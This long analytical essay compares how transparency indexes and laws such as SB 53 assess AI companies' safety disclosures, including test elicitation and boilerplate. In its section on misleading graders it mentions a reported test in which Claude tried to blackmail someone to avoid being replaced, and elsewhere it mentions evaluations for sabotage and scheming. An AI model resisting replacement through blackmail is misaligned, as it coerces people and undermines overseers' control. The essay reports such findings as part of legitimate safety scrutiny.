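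That zero may be out of date, because the FMTI team compiled xAI's report in May and June 2025 and xAI published a new framework in August. xAI could still have responded to its scores after publishing it, but didn't. A lenient scorer who applied the indicator to the limit itself would give the point because xAI has stated how much harm is too much. A strict scorer would refuse because a threshold is supposed to determine what the company does, and xAI doesn't tie the limit to a decision.

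SaferAI scored the limit of 100 deaths at 50% as a definition of risk tolerance, deducting marks because it doesn't cover loss of control. SaferAI also looks for a pair of measurable thresholds, which Stelling and colleagues call a key risk indicator (such as a score on a test of virology knowledge) and a key control indicator (such as the share of attempts to bypass the safeguards that succeed). If a model reaches the first threshold, the company must meet the second. The limit of 100 deaths can't serve as either threshold, because nobody can count the deaths before the company releases the model.

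The Future of Life Institute (FLI) panel grades whole frameworks, and it gave xAI's a D+ in the Winter 2025 edition and a D in the Summer 2026 edition. In the winter edition, FLI credited xAI with quantitative thresholds but objected that they covered few risks and that the framework didn't specify what would happen if a model crossed one. FLI repeated the second objection in the summer edition.

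| Method | Published result | Estimate for the limit alone | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMTI | 0, perhaps for an older document | 0 or 1 | Stating a level of unacceptable harm |
| SaferAI | 50% for defining a tolerance | 50% | Precision, and coverage of every kind of risk |
| FLI panel | D+, then D, for the whole framework | D | Numbers, but mainly what follows from them |

xAI would probably get the same scores from the FMTI and SaferAI if its limit were a million deaths, since both look for a stated limit and not a sensible one. A panelist could mark it down.

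Anthropic is a useful comparison because it almost certainly has the FMTI's point for thresholds. Six companies lack that point, and Wan and colleagues name five of them, which don't include Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic can't be the sixth, because OpenAI has only two points that Anthropic lacks and neither is for thresholds. If Anthropic lacked the thresholds point, OpenAI would lack it too, and the total would be seven.

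The panel advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. xAI's framework already had quantitative thresholds, but it got a lower grade than Anthropic's (D+ against C+ in the winter). The panel apparently gives little credit for a quantitative threshold if nothing happens when a model exceeds it.

### Anthropic's outside testers

Anthropic's system card from May 2025 names at least six outside bodies that examined the model. Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, checked an early version for signs of sabotage. Eleos AI Research looked into the model's possible welfare. Deloitte did expert red-teaming, an American nuclear agency assessed nuclear and radiological risks, and the American and British governments' AI institutes ran joint tests.

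Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* scores Anthropic's disclosures about external testing on two indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). It gives Anthropic a 1 for disclosing which parties it contracted to evaluate risks, and a 0 on the indicator for testing before release. To pass the second indicator, a company has to name the testers, describe the terms of the work (such as who controls publication of the results) and disclose any payments. Anthropic had named its testers but not disclosed the terms.

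A company can also pass the second indicator by disclosing that nobody outside tested its model. It would then get the point that Anthropic, with six testers, did not. This is reasonable in an index of transparency, but it means the point is not evidence of outside testing. The published category totals imply that only IBM and Writer got the point, but don't show how either company earned it.

The first indicator doesn't strictly require testers' names either. Its model answer lists two non-profits, five independent contractors and 20 researchers without naming them. The notes call for these numbers, but the scorers accepted Anthropic's disclosure, which gave names and no count. Both kinds of disclosure are useful, but readers need the names to judge whether the testers were any good.

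SaferAI would give this passage no credit because it appears in a system card. If Anthropic had made the same arrangements a standing commitment in its framework, they would probably score about 50%, since the passage specifies who tests what but has an important gap on terms.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) panel had more information. FLI staff recorded in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) that two of the system card's 122 pages covered external evaluations, compared with 36 on tests for the most severe risks. Page counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that a reader could learn little about the external evaluators' work.

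This passage has no published grade of its own. Anthropic got a B for risk assessment in Winter 2025, but that grade was based on six indicators and later evidence. A C would be a reasonable estimate for the passage, which would earn credit for the range of testers and lose marks for the missing terms.

### Independence, access and timing

A reader might want to know more than whether a company names its testers, and the methods treat the reader's other questions very differently.

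| Question | FMTI | SaferAI | FLI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested the model? | Names needed for one point | Counts only promises in a framework | Part of the evidence |
| Were they independent? | Terms and payments must be public, but any terms will do | Counts only promises in a framework | Judges how independent they were |
| What access did they have? | Not in the pass standard | Counts only promises in a framework | Judges whether it was meaningful |
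| Did they finish before broad internal use? | Not in the pass standard | Counts only promises in a framework | Part of the evidence in 2026 |

A company that paid its testers and could veto their findings would pass the FMTI's independence indicator if it disclosed this, but the FLI panel would hold the arrangement against it. In Winter 2025, the panel's reviewers found that outside evaluators across the industry were not truly independent. They wanted Anthropic to use "uncensored and credibly independent external evaluators", and they warned Google DeepMind against selecting and paying its own evaluators. They credited the Chinese company Z.ai with letting outsiders publish their results uncensored, although Z.ai still got a D+ for risk assessment.

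Access matters because a tester can only find problems in what the company provides. Apollo had an early version of Claude Opus 4 and Eleos an intermediate one, so their findings may not fully apply to the released model. It helps when outsiders describe their own access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and disclosed that Anthropic had shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. The review came out in October, months after Claude Opus 4, so it couldn't count as testing before release. A panelist could give credit for it under the FLI Index's separate indicator for independent reviews.

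Like Anthropic, OpenAI gets an FMTI point for disclosing its contractors and none for testing before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its outside testers finished only after some broad internal use. The FMTI scores don't reflect this because neither depends on when the testing ended.

The panel treated it as a weakness but still ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in Summer 2026, with a C+, because of its broad testing. Another panel could reasonably have given a lower grade. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, not after.

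### How far the rankings agree

The methods score single passages differently, but their overall rankings are more similar. Seven companies appear in both the 2025 FMTI and the Winter 2025 FLI Index, the FLI edition whose evidence is closest in date to the FMTI's.

| Company | FMTI score | FMTI rank | FLI score | FLI rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.67 | 1 | 0 |
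| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.08 | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.31 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 1.02 | 6 | 4 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.10 | 5 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.98 | 7 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 7 | 1.17 | 4 | 9 |

A standard measure of agreement between rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With *n* companies and a difference *d* between each company's two ranks, the formula is:

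> **correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))**

The squared differences in rank add up to 16, so the rank correlation is 1 − 96/336, or about 0.71. Two unrelated rankings of seven companies would agree at least this well about 4% of the time.

Almost all of the agreement comes from both indexes putting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI above the other four companies. Among those four, the correlation is −0.4. Four companies are too few to conclude that the indexes really disagree about them, especially since their FLI scores range only from 0.98 to 1.17. But someone choosing between Meta and DeepSeek would learn very little from the overall correlation of 0.71.

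The Summer 2026 FLI scores give a slightly higher correlation. That edition also covers Mistral, so the two rankings have eight companies in common. The squared rank differences add up to 18, and the correlation is 1 − 108/504, or about 0.79. Without Mistral, which is near the bottom of both rankings, it would be 0.75. The higher correlation is weak evidence that the methods have converged, because the FMTI scores are from 2025 and the FLI evidence goes up to June 2026.

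SaferAI's ranking is less like the FMTI's, with a correlation of 0.54 across the six companies they have in common. Both put Anthropic first and xAI last, but SaferAI ranks OpenAI and Meta two places higher than the FMTI does, and Google and Amazon two places lower.

### Why xAI and DeepSeek move

xAI and DeepSeek account for 13 of the 16 squared differences in the winter comparison. Part of the explanation is in the FMTI's category scores. This table converts them from percentages into points for two groups of indicators.

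| Company | Computing power and basic facts about the model (of 13) | Risks and safeguards (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 7 |
| Google | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 2 |
| Meta | 5 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 |

DeepSeek does well on subjects that the FLI Index doesn't cover. It disclosed how long the final training run took, what hardware it used, who provided the computing power and how the company allocated it internally. None of this would persuade a panelist that its models are safe. DeepSeek also has no safety framework and, unlike xAI, didn't answer the institute's winter survey.

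If the FMTI consisted only of the ten indicators on risks and safeguards, its correlation with the winter FLI scores would rise from 0.71 to about 0.80. So some of the disagreement comes from the two indexes covering different subjects, regardless of how they score them.

It can't explain xAI's results, since xAI has none of those ten points. Timing and participation probably matter more here. The FMTI scored xAI on Grok 3, using a report that xAI hadn't written. By 8 November, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, xAI had published its framework, shared more about how it assesses risk and answered the survey. Its grades were low, a D+ for the framework and a D for risk assessment, but they were enough for fourth place in a weak group.

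xAI then skipped the survey for the Summer 2026 edition, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Among the eight companies in both indexes, xAI is now sixth on the FLI Index and eighth on the FMTI, so the two rankings are closer than before. DeepSeek has moved the other way and is now three places lower on the FLI Index, up from two.

### The companies missing from the comparison

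The FLI Index doesn't grade IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs, the FMTI's three highest scorers. Their absence matters much more than the exact value of the correlation, because including them could reverse the result. If the panel had graded all three in the winter and they had taken the top three places in the same order as on the FMTI, the correlation for ten companies would be 0.90. If they had come last in the reverse order, it would be −0.42.

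IBM could get a low grade from a panelist assessing dangerous capabilities, despite its 95 points on the FMTI. It has all five of the index's points on risks, and it published test scores for seven kinds of harm, including explicit content, discrimination, violence and substance abuse. The panelist would look for other tests, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. IBM might answer that its Granite models are too small for this to be a serious concern. The panelist would have to judge that answer separately, because the FMTI score doesn't measure whether it is right.

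The FMTI scored each company on its flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5, while the FLI panel assesses the whole company and its current models. A company that released a much better documented model that autumn could improve its FLI grade while its FMTI score stayed the same.

### Information sharing and existential safety

Comparing domains within the FLI Index avoids most of these problems, since the panel, the companies and the dates are the same. Reviewers grade only the domains they know about, though, so the graders may differ between domains. In Summer 2026, the three leading companies got a B+ or B- for information sharing but a D+ or D for existential safety.

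The other six companies also did better on information sharing than on existential safety, where all six got an F. A company can raise its information-sharing grade a good deal by publishing system prompts or a specification of how its models should behave, for example, but for existential safety it has to convince the panel that its methods would work. The panel found Anthropic's classifiers for blocking dangerous requests and Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring, among other efforts, constructive but inadequate.

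Each domain has its own written standards, and those for existential safety may be harder to meet, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how far openness exceeds safety. Still, the panel had another reason not to treat openness as a substitute for safety. It found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

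The FMTI's correlation with the FLI's Winter 2025 grades for information sharing is only 0.63, lower than the 0.71 for the overall scores, even though information sharing is the FLI domain closest to the FMTI's subject. Meta is one reason. It ranked fifth of the seven companies on the FMTI but last for information sharing, with a D-. The FLI advised Meta to answer its survey, sign the EU's code of practice, join international reporting efforts and put more substance in its model cards. Meta's FMTI points came partly from basic facts about Llama 4, such as its architecture, which the FLI domain doesn't cover.

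## How a report can satisfy every item and say little

A company can satisfy every item on a rater's list without giving the information the rater wanted. Writing just enough to do this is called *checkbox compliance*. The text is often *boilerplate*, so general that it could appear unchanged in another company's report. But a report can also be long, specific to one model and full of test results, and still leave out what a reader needs to interpret those results.

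### Vague answers to precise questions

Some of the clearest examples come from the European Union, where companies fill in the same form. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data, and the AI Office provides a template. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. In the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), researchers at Trinity College Dublin graded 38 of the 39 summaries they had found by then.

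The template has a field for the websites a company crawled, but no company named the sites. Most wrote that they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated versions, but didn't say which version. A newspaper therefore can't look up its articles to find out whether a model learned from them. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, without saying how much or when it collected the rest. Mistral didn't name its crawler, whereas IBM earned its FMTI point for crawling by naming its own.

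Microsoft's summary has a different fault. It describes a policy but not its use. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a technique to filter out illegal content, which would be true even if it had never applied the technique to this model's data. Someone whose private information or copyrighted work might be in that data can't tell whether the company removed anything.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) designed the grading method, which scores transparency and usefulness separately. Most summaries got a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness, because readers could do little with the information. A yes/no item on whether a company had published a summary would have given all 38 a point.

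One group assigned these grades based on its own reading of the law. The researchers concluded that most companies were trying to "box-tick" their way out of their obligations, but the AI Office might read "sufficiently detailed" more leniently. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which now covers 80 summaries, reports that the Office is investigating compliance.

### Test results without their conditions

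A model's score on a safety test depends partly on how hard the testers tried to get it to perform well. They might let it use software tools, give it several attempts, or fix the formatting of its answers. This effort is called elicitation, and if it is poor, a dangerous model can look harmless.

Stein-Perlman's June 2025 analysis, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, collects several cases in which a different set-up produced a much higher score.

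| Test | Company's first score | Later or outside score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research ability | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | The company counted several attempts instead of one |
| One set of Meta's cyberattack tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers used better elicitation |
| Some of the AI research tasks in RE-Bench, for Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR ran the tests instead of Anthropic |

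Anthropic did warn readers that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but it didn't explain why. Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, so they don't show how large the error usually is. He also thinks Meta's model wasn't dangerous, but argues that the tests Meta relied on to rule out the danger couldn't have shown this.

Sometimes a report leaves out the score. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on three simulated computer networks and reported "generally higher performance" than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 had succeeded on two of the three, so Opus 4 might have succeeded on all of them.

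Tests by outsiders need context too. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviews evaluation reports and finds that most omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and finds areas where companies disclose little.

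### A conclusion without the reasoning

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that companies publish test results and a reassuring conclusion without explaining how they got from one to the other. In his OpenAI example, the company wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". This meant that its model o3 was close to OpenAI's threshold for high risk but had not crossed it.

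The evidence was four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", meaning it could hardly register further improvement. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. These results seem to suggest that o3 was dangerous, and they don't rule it out. OpenAI didn't explain why it concluded otherwise, or what result would have changed its mind.

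OpenAI may have had a good reason for its conclusion. For example, it might have thought that making a weapon takes practical skills that written tests don't measure. If it had written this down, a biologist could have checked the claim and asked for a test of those skills. Without that explanation, the biologist can disagree with the conclusion but can't examine how OpenAI reached it from the four results.

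A rater who asks whether OpenAI published the results of its biology tests would have to give it the point. To assess more than publication, the item would also have to cover the reasoning, and someone would have to judge whether that reasoning was sound.

Saman Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on system cards from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, proposes testing whether an outside reader can follow a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, then to an account of the remaining risk. A card that fails can still be candid and detailed, but for the reader it is largely a "summary of institutional judgement".

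### Replies to the June 2025 analysis

One LessWrong commenter called *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* "a bit circular" and asked who decides what counts as a good test. The question is fair for elicitation, since a tester can always try harder. It is a weaker objection to the complaint about reasoning, because a company can state what result would change its mind even if people disagree about the ideal test.

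Another commenter partly defended Anthropic against Stein-Perlman's complaint that two of its thresholds for dangerous biological capabilities were absurdly high. The commenter argued that high thresholds were reasonable because current tests don't require a model to remember things for long or learn as it works, so a good score is weak evidence of usefulness in the real world. But the commenter couldn't see why Anthropic would then think Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous and Claude Sonnet 4 wasn't, and agreed that Anthropic should be more open about its reasoning.

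More basically, Stein-Perlman doubted that the tests mattered much, since he didn't expect the results to change companies' safeguards or release decisions often. If he is right, a clearer explanation in a system card would help outsiders judge the company's reasoning but might not change what the company does.

### Whether the 2026 system cards are better

Nobody seems to have repeated his exercise on the 2026 system cards, and the other evidence is mixed. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with solid tests and "strong elicitation" in assessing its models' ability to do AI research and to scheme. That is an improvement in the kind of test on which METR had more than doubled Anthropic's score. Anthropic also gave reasons for its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.7 and biological and chemical weapons.

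But Anthropic still had qualitative thresholds, so readers can't always tell what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Comparing companies is also still hard. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that companies reporting the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings.

Companies increasingly accept that a model may be dangerous and argue that their safeguards are sufficient, as OpenAI did when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk in February 2026. Readers then need a reason to believe the safeguards work, but few companies in the 2025 FMTI had published any test results for theirs. The missing step may therefore have moved from the capability tests to the safeguards.

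### What California requires

Laws can also invite minimal answers if they list subjects without stating how much a company has to write about each. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, is a good example.

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases one, with seven basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and a way to contact the company. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million also has to summarise four things:

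- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved"
- other steps it took to follow its safety framework

Suppose that Halden, the invented company, is large enough for this rule to apply and publishes the following.

> Halden assessed the model for catastrophic risks under its safety framework. It found no risk that it considers unacceptable given its safeguards. Halden involved third-party evaluators to an extent appropriate to the model's capabilities. It also took the other steps that its framework requires for a model of this kind.

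Each sentence covers one of the four subjects, but a reader learns almost nothing. Halden could reuse the passage for its next model, and a competitor could publish it after changing the name.

California might well accept a report that covers every required item but gives little information. The law doesn't define "summary" or set a minimum length. It encourages but explicitly does not require companies to match the industry's best practices. A company can use a system card as its transparency report, and no official has to approve the report before the model's release.

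The second and third sentences are the easiest to challenge. The law requires a summary of the results, and Halden has given only its opinion of them. Calling the outsiders' involvement appropriate doesn't show how much they were involved. The law also requires courts to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes, and the legislature wrote that the public needs "standardized, and objective reporting". But Halden's lawyers could answer that the same legislature chose only to encourage more informative disclosures. I can't predict the outcome any better than they can, so the question is open until a court or regulator settles it.

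A useful version wouldn't need to be much longer:

> We ran a trial with 40 volunteers to test whether the model could help novices plan a biological attack. Those with the model completed 31% of the steps, and those without it completed 24%. We would have stopped the release at 40%. Two outside laboratories had the final model for three weeks and published their findings without our approval. We also added a filter that blocked 97 of 100 attempts to get advice on weapons.

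A critic could object that 40 volunteers are too few or that 40% is too high a limit, but couldn't make either objection to the first version.

Another Californian law, AB 2013, has a similar gap. It requires a "high-level summary" of training data in 12 categories but, as Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* points out, doesn't define how much detail this takes. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is suing to overturn the law, arguing in part that it is unconstitutionally vague. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company's free-speech argument is the greater threat to SB 53 and similar laws. Still, vague wording can both let a company write little and give it an argument against the law.

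### What other laws and codes require

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the tests themselves should be valid and reproducible. A test is valid if the score reflects what the model can do, and reproducible if another team can repeat it and get the same result. Poor elicitation makes a test less valid, so Meta's 5% would be a problem under the code even if Meta had reported it accurately. Halden's first version wouldn't show that its tests met either standard.

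A company could write that its tests are "valid and reproducible" and stop there, so someone with enough expertise and information has to check the claim. Companies reporting on their training data in the EU have already left out the websites they had crawled, even though the template had a field for them.

New York's RAISE Act and a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, also require safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Of the three states, only Illinois requires yearly outside audits. A proposed federal law would let a government agency set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, according to a bill summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The agency could then rule out empty answers without waiting for a court case.

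Such requirements are hard to set while researchers are still working out how to test models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to a blueprint for a federal law on these grounds, arguing that comparable transparency reports depend on methods that don't yet exist. But a regulator could already require a company to state how many attempts a model had, which tools it could use and what score would have stopped the release.

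There is little evidence on how companies are responding to these laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said it was too early to assess the effects of SB 53 and the EU's code in detail. In November 2026, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, *Trust but Verify* (2026), still listed the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices California had to make.

### Why companies write the minimum

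Once a company knows what earns a point, the cheapest text that earns it is worth writing. Let *v* be the value of the point to the company, *s* the pass standard and *c*(*s*) the cost of a disclosure that just meets it. If the company cares only about its score, and better disclosures cost more, then:

> **it writes a disclosure of quality *s* if *v* > *c*(*s*), and nothing otherwise**

A stricter standard leads some companies to publish more and others to decide that the point is no longer worth earning. The FMTI's tightened standards should have reduced the number of empty answers, but they could also have made some companies less willing to answer.

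A detailed list of training data takes time to write, and it could also help competitors or give a copyright holder evidence for a lawsuit. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally break a disclosure law to avoid the more serious liability that disclosure could bring. People can enforce California's AB 2013 through the state's unfair competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. EU fines for breaking some transparency rules can be much higher, at up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

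SB 53 also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so it could be penalised for breaking any precise promise it makes there. "We may pause development" is legally safer for the company than "we will pause if the model scores above 40%".

The minimum is also easy to find. METR (2025) published a free sample framework, based mainly on the EU's code and partly on SB 53, with example wording and blanks to fill in. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with the rules, isn't state of the art and doesn't reduce risks to acceptable levels. A small company might reasonably start from it and add its own tests and thresholds, but another could just fill in the blanks.

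Companies that already publish a lot have a different incentive, because a stricter standard adds less work for them than for their rivals. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Fortune (2026) reported one expert's view that a stronger law could help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. Readers would benefit from better reports whatever OpenAI's motive.

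### What a minimal disclosure is still worth

The best argument for a thin disclosure is that it creates a record. If no outsider had tested Halden's model, the third sentence of the company's disclosure would be false, and SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing such risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. So Halden has committed itself to a few claims that someone inside the company could disprove.

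OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex shows how outsiders can use such a record. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk, for example to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Because the framework was published, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, could cite it when accusing OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards and so violating SB 53.

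OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI also called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards applied more narrowly. A vaguer promise makes it easier for a company to say that it meant something else. If Halden's framework were equally vague, its promise to take "the other steps that its framework requires" would be of very little use in such a dispute.

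A record also has to stay the same long enough for people to use it. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, but a company might decide that a small change in wording isn't material. *Silent Revision* (2026) aims to measure undisclosed changes to companies' safety frameworks.

A thin disclosure is therefore better than silence if it contains at least one claim that someone could show to be false. A rater could require at least one such claim for a pass. Halden's first version would barely meet that standard, while the second contains at least half a dozen such claims.

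### How graders can be misled

Expert graders can recognise an empty four-sentence answer. They may find it harder to see what is missing from a long and technical one.

*Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a Future of Life Institute grading sheet, lists the page counts of model cards and includes notes such as "High level of detail". The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is 122 pages long, but Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic mostly didn't explain what its thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. A panelist who saw only the page count would probably expect a better argument than the card contains.

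The same card has 29 pages on the models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). One LessWrong commenter searched it for details of a widely reported test in which Claude tried to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and found only a few lines. Anthropic later published a fuller account. Stein-Perlman replied that it wasn't obvious what more the card could have usefully disclosed, and that Anthropic's case for releasing the model didn't depend on these tests. Even so, a long section can contain little about what a reader wants to know.

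Technical polish can also mislead. Google DeepMind's first score of 0.15 looked as precise as the later 0.72, and a panelist would need to know about the number of attempts to see why 0.15 was too low. Few panelists are experts in all three of biology, cybersecurity and machine learning, so most have to trust some of what they read.

When a company leaves something out, readers may also rely on their opinion of the company to judge what is missing. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic scored lower than METR because its elicitation was worse, but added that there might be "a fine reason" for this. Another grader might give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt but not xAI for the same omission. This is partly justified, since a company's past conduct is evidence of whether it can be trusted. But in the FLI Index, conduct already counts towards governance, so a company with a good reputation could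 benefit from it twice.

There is no direct evidence that any of this has raised a published grade. The Future of Life Institute's panel listed Anthropic's "comparatively detailed safety framework" among the company's strengths, but detail is a merit when readers can learn from it what the company will do. The panel's low regard for signatures also suggests that it doesn't reward every reassuring document.

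A rater could test for these effects by preparing two versions of a system card with the same tests, results and reasoning, one twice as long as the other, and giving each to a different group of experts. Other groups could grade the same text with and without the company's name. Seven reviewers would be too few to divide this way, but a large effect might show with the 20 or more that Alaga and colleagues recommend.

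## Measuring generic wording in disclosures

Expert graders recognise boilerplate by reading, but accounting researchers compare tens of thousands of annual reports, so they use software to count it. The counts measure how generic a company's wording is, and researchers have tested whether investors and analysts respond to generic wording.

### Phrases that many companies share

Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, examined 87,608 annual reports from companies in 42 countries outside the United States. They define boilerplate as standardised text "so prevalent that it is unlikely to be informative". Like plagiarism detection, their method relies on the fact that two writers rarely choose the same run of words by chance, even on the same subject.

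The software lists every sequence of four words within a sentence. It flags a sentence containing a sequence that appears in at least 60% of the reports from the company's home country. But the most common sequences are often harmless, such as "as a result of", or come from text that regulators require. Lang and Stice-Lawrence therefore exclude any sentence with a sequence that appears in more than 80% of the country's reports, or in at least 75% of the reports from all countries. The measure is then:

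> **boilerplate = words in the remaining flagged sentences ÷ all words in the report**

Boilerplate averages about 7%. The median rose from 5.9% in 1998 to 7.9% in 2004, then fell to 5.4% by 2011. Part of the fall probably came from international accounting standards, which several countries made compulsory in 2005. When a company adopted them, its boilerplate fell by about 0.8 of a percentage point. By contrast, *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that American reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013, with more boilerplate.

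To test whether boilerplate matters, Lang and Stice-Lawrence combined it with a measure of long sentences and long words. Companies whose combined score rose tended to have fewer analysts and less investment from mutual funds the next year. Their share prices also stayed unchanged on more days, which suggests less trading. Lang and Stice-Lawrence attribute these results mainly to boilerplate, but hesitate to say it caused them. A company that is becoming more prominent might both attract analysts and hire better writers. *Discussion of "Textual analysis and international financial reporting"* (Chen and Li, 2015) examines other explanations for the findings.

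### Names, dates and amounts

American companies have to describe their main risks in their annual reports, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wants them to avoid listing risks that could apply to any company. For example, an SEC official told the building-materials company Eagle Materials that its warning about the economy and its pension assets was "too broad and generic".

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured how specific these sections are. They used software that recognises seven kinds of detail: people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates. The formula is:

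> **specificity = number of such details ÷ number of words, leaving out common words such as "the" and "of"**

The 14,865 risk sections from 2006 to 2011 averaged about 0.05 details per word, or five per 100 words. One example of a specific section comes from a vehicle-parts company in Portland, Oregon, which gave the sum it had set aside for contaminated soil and groundwater. The generic example comes from the manufacturer Tennant, which warned that a long interruption to its computer systems could reduce its sales.

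To check the measure, Hope and colleagues asked accounting students to rate 95 risk sections from 1 to 5. The students' ratings correlated at 0.51 with the software's scores, which is decent agreement. But the students had seen sample sentences that became more specific mainly by adding names and a percentage, so they may have agreed with the software partly because they had learned its rule.

Hope and colleagues then looked at share prices in the three days around each report's publication. They measured the size of the price change but not its direction, since a precise description of a risk can be good or bad news. Prices moved more when the risk section was more specific. A one-standard-deviation increase in specificity (0.03) was associated with an extra movement of 0.08 percentage points, compared with an average movement of 4%. Among the specific details, sums of money and dates had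 the strongest association with price movement.

The effect is small, but it doesn't seem to come from a permanent feature of the companies. Hope and colleagues compared the 2006 scores with price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required risk sections in annual reports, and found no link.

Hope and colleagues also studied 627 sets of forecasts from Morgan Stanley, whose analysts give an optimistic, a central and a pessimistic value for each company's shares. If analysts understand a company's risks, the share price should end up further from the central forecast when they give a wider range. The researchers found this pattern for the fifth of companies with the most specific risk sections, but no clear pattern for the fifth with the least specific.

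These results may not apply to AI companies, because the price effect was statistically significant only among companies that reported no spending on research and development, and AI developers spend heavily on it. The evidence that the effect differs between companies with and without such spending is weak for prices but stronger for trading volume. Companies with more research spending also wrote slightly less specific risk sections, probably because details can help competitors. Google made a similar argument when it refused to disclose its computing power to the FMTI.

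### Vague commitments

A company can name many people and places without promising anything definite. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk*, looked only at what companies promised to do about climate change. According to IPE, a publication for pension investors, they classified a paragraph as specific if it contained detailed performance information, details of actions, or "tangible and verifiable targets". Their index is:

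> **cheap talk index = vague commitments ÷ all commitments**

They applied it to 14,584 annual reports from large companies between 2010 and 2020. There were too many paragraphs to classify by hand, so they used ClimateBERT, a language model they had trained on about two million paragraphs about climate.

In slides on the study, Bingler and colleagues compare the index with other evidence about the companies:

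| Evidence | Link with vague commitments |
|---|---|
| Growth in total emissions | None over 2010–2020, but faster growth among vaguer companies in 2017–2020 |
| Negative news about the environment | More of it among vaguer companies |
| Support for a voluntary framework on climate reporting | Slightly vaguer, by about 3 percentage points |
| A target that an outside body has checked | None |
| Pressure from a group of investors on that particular company | Less vague, by about 4 to 6 percentage points |

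The result on emissions is less convincing because it doesn't hold for the whole period. The news results are also hard to interpret, because companies might write vague promises in response to bad publicity, or get bad publicity because they do little about their promises. But the result on voluntary support fits the FLI panel's view that a signature deserves little credit.

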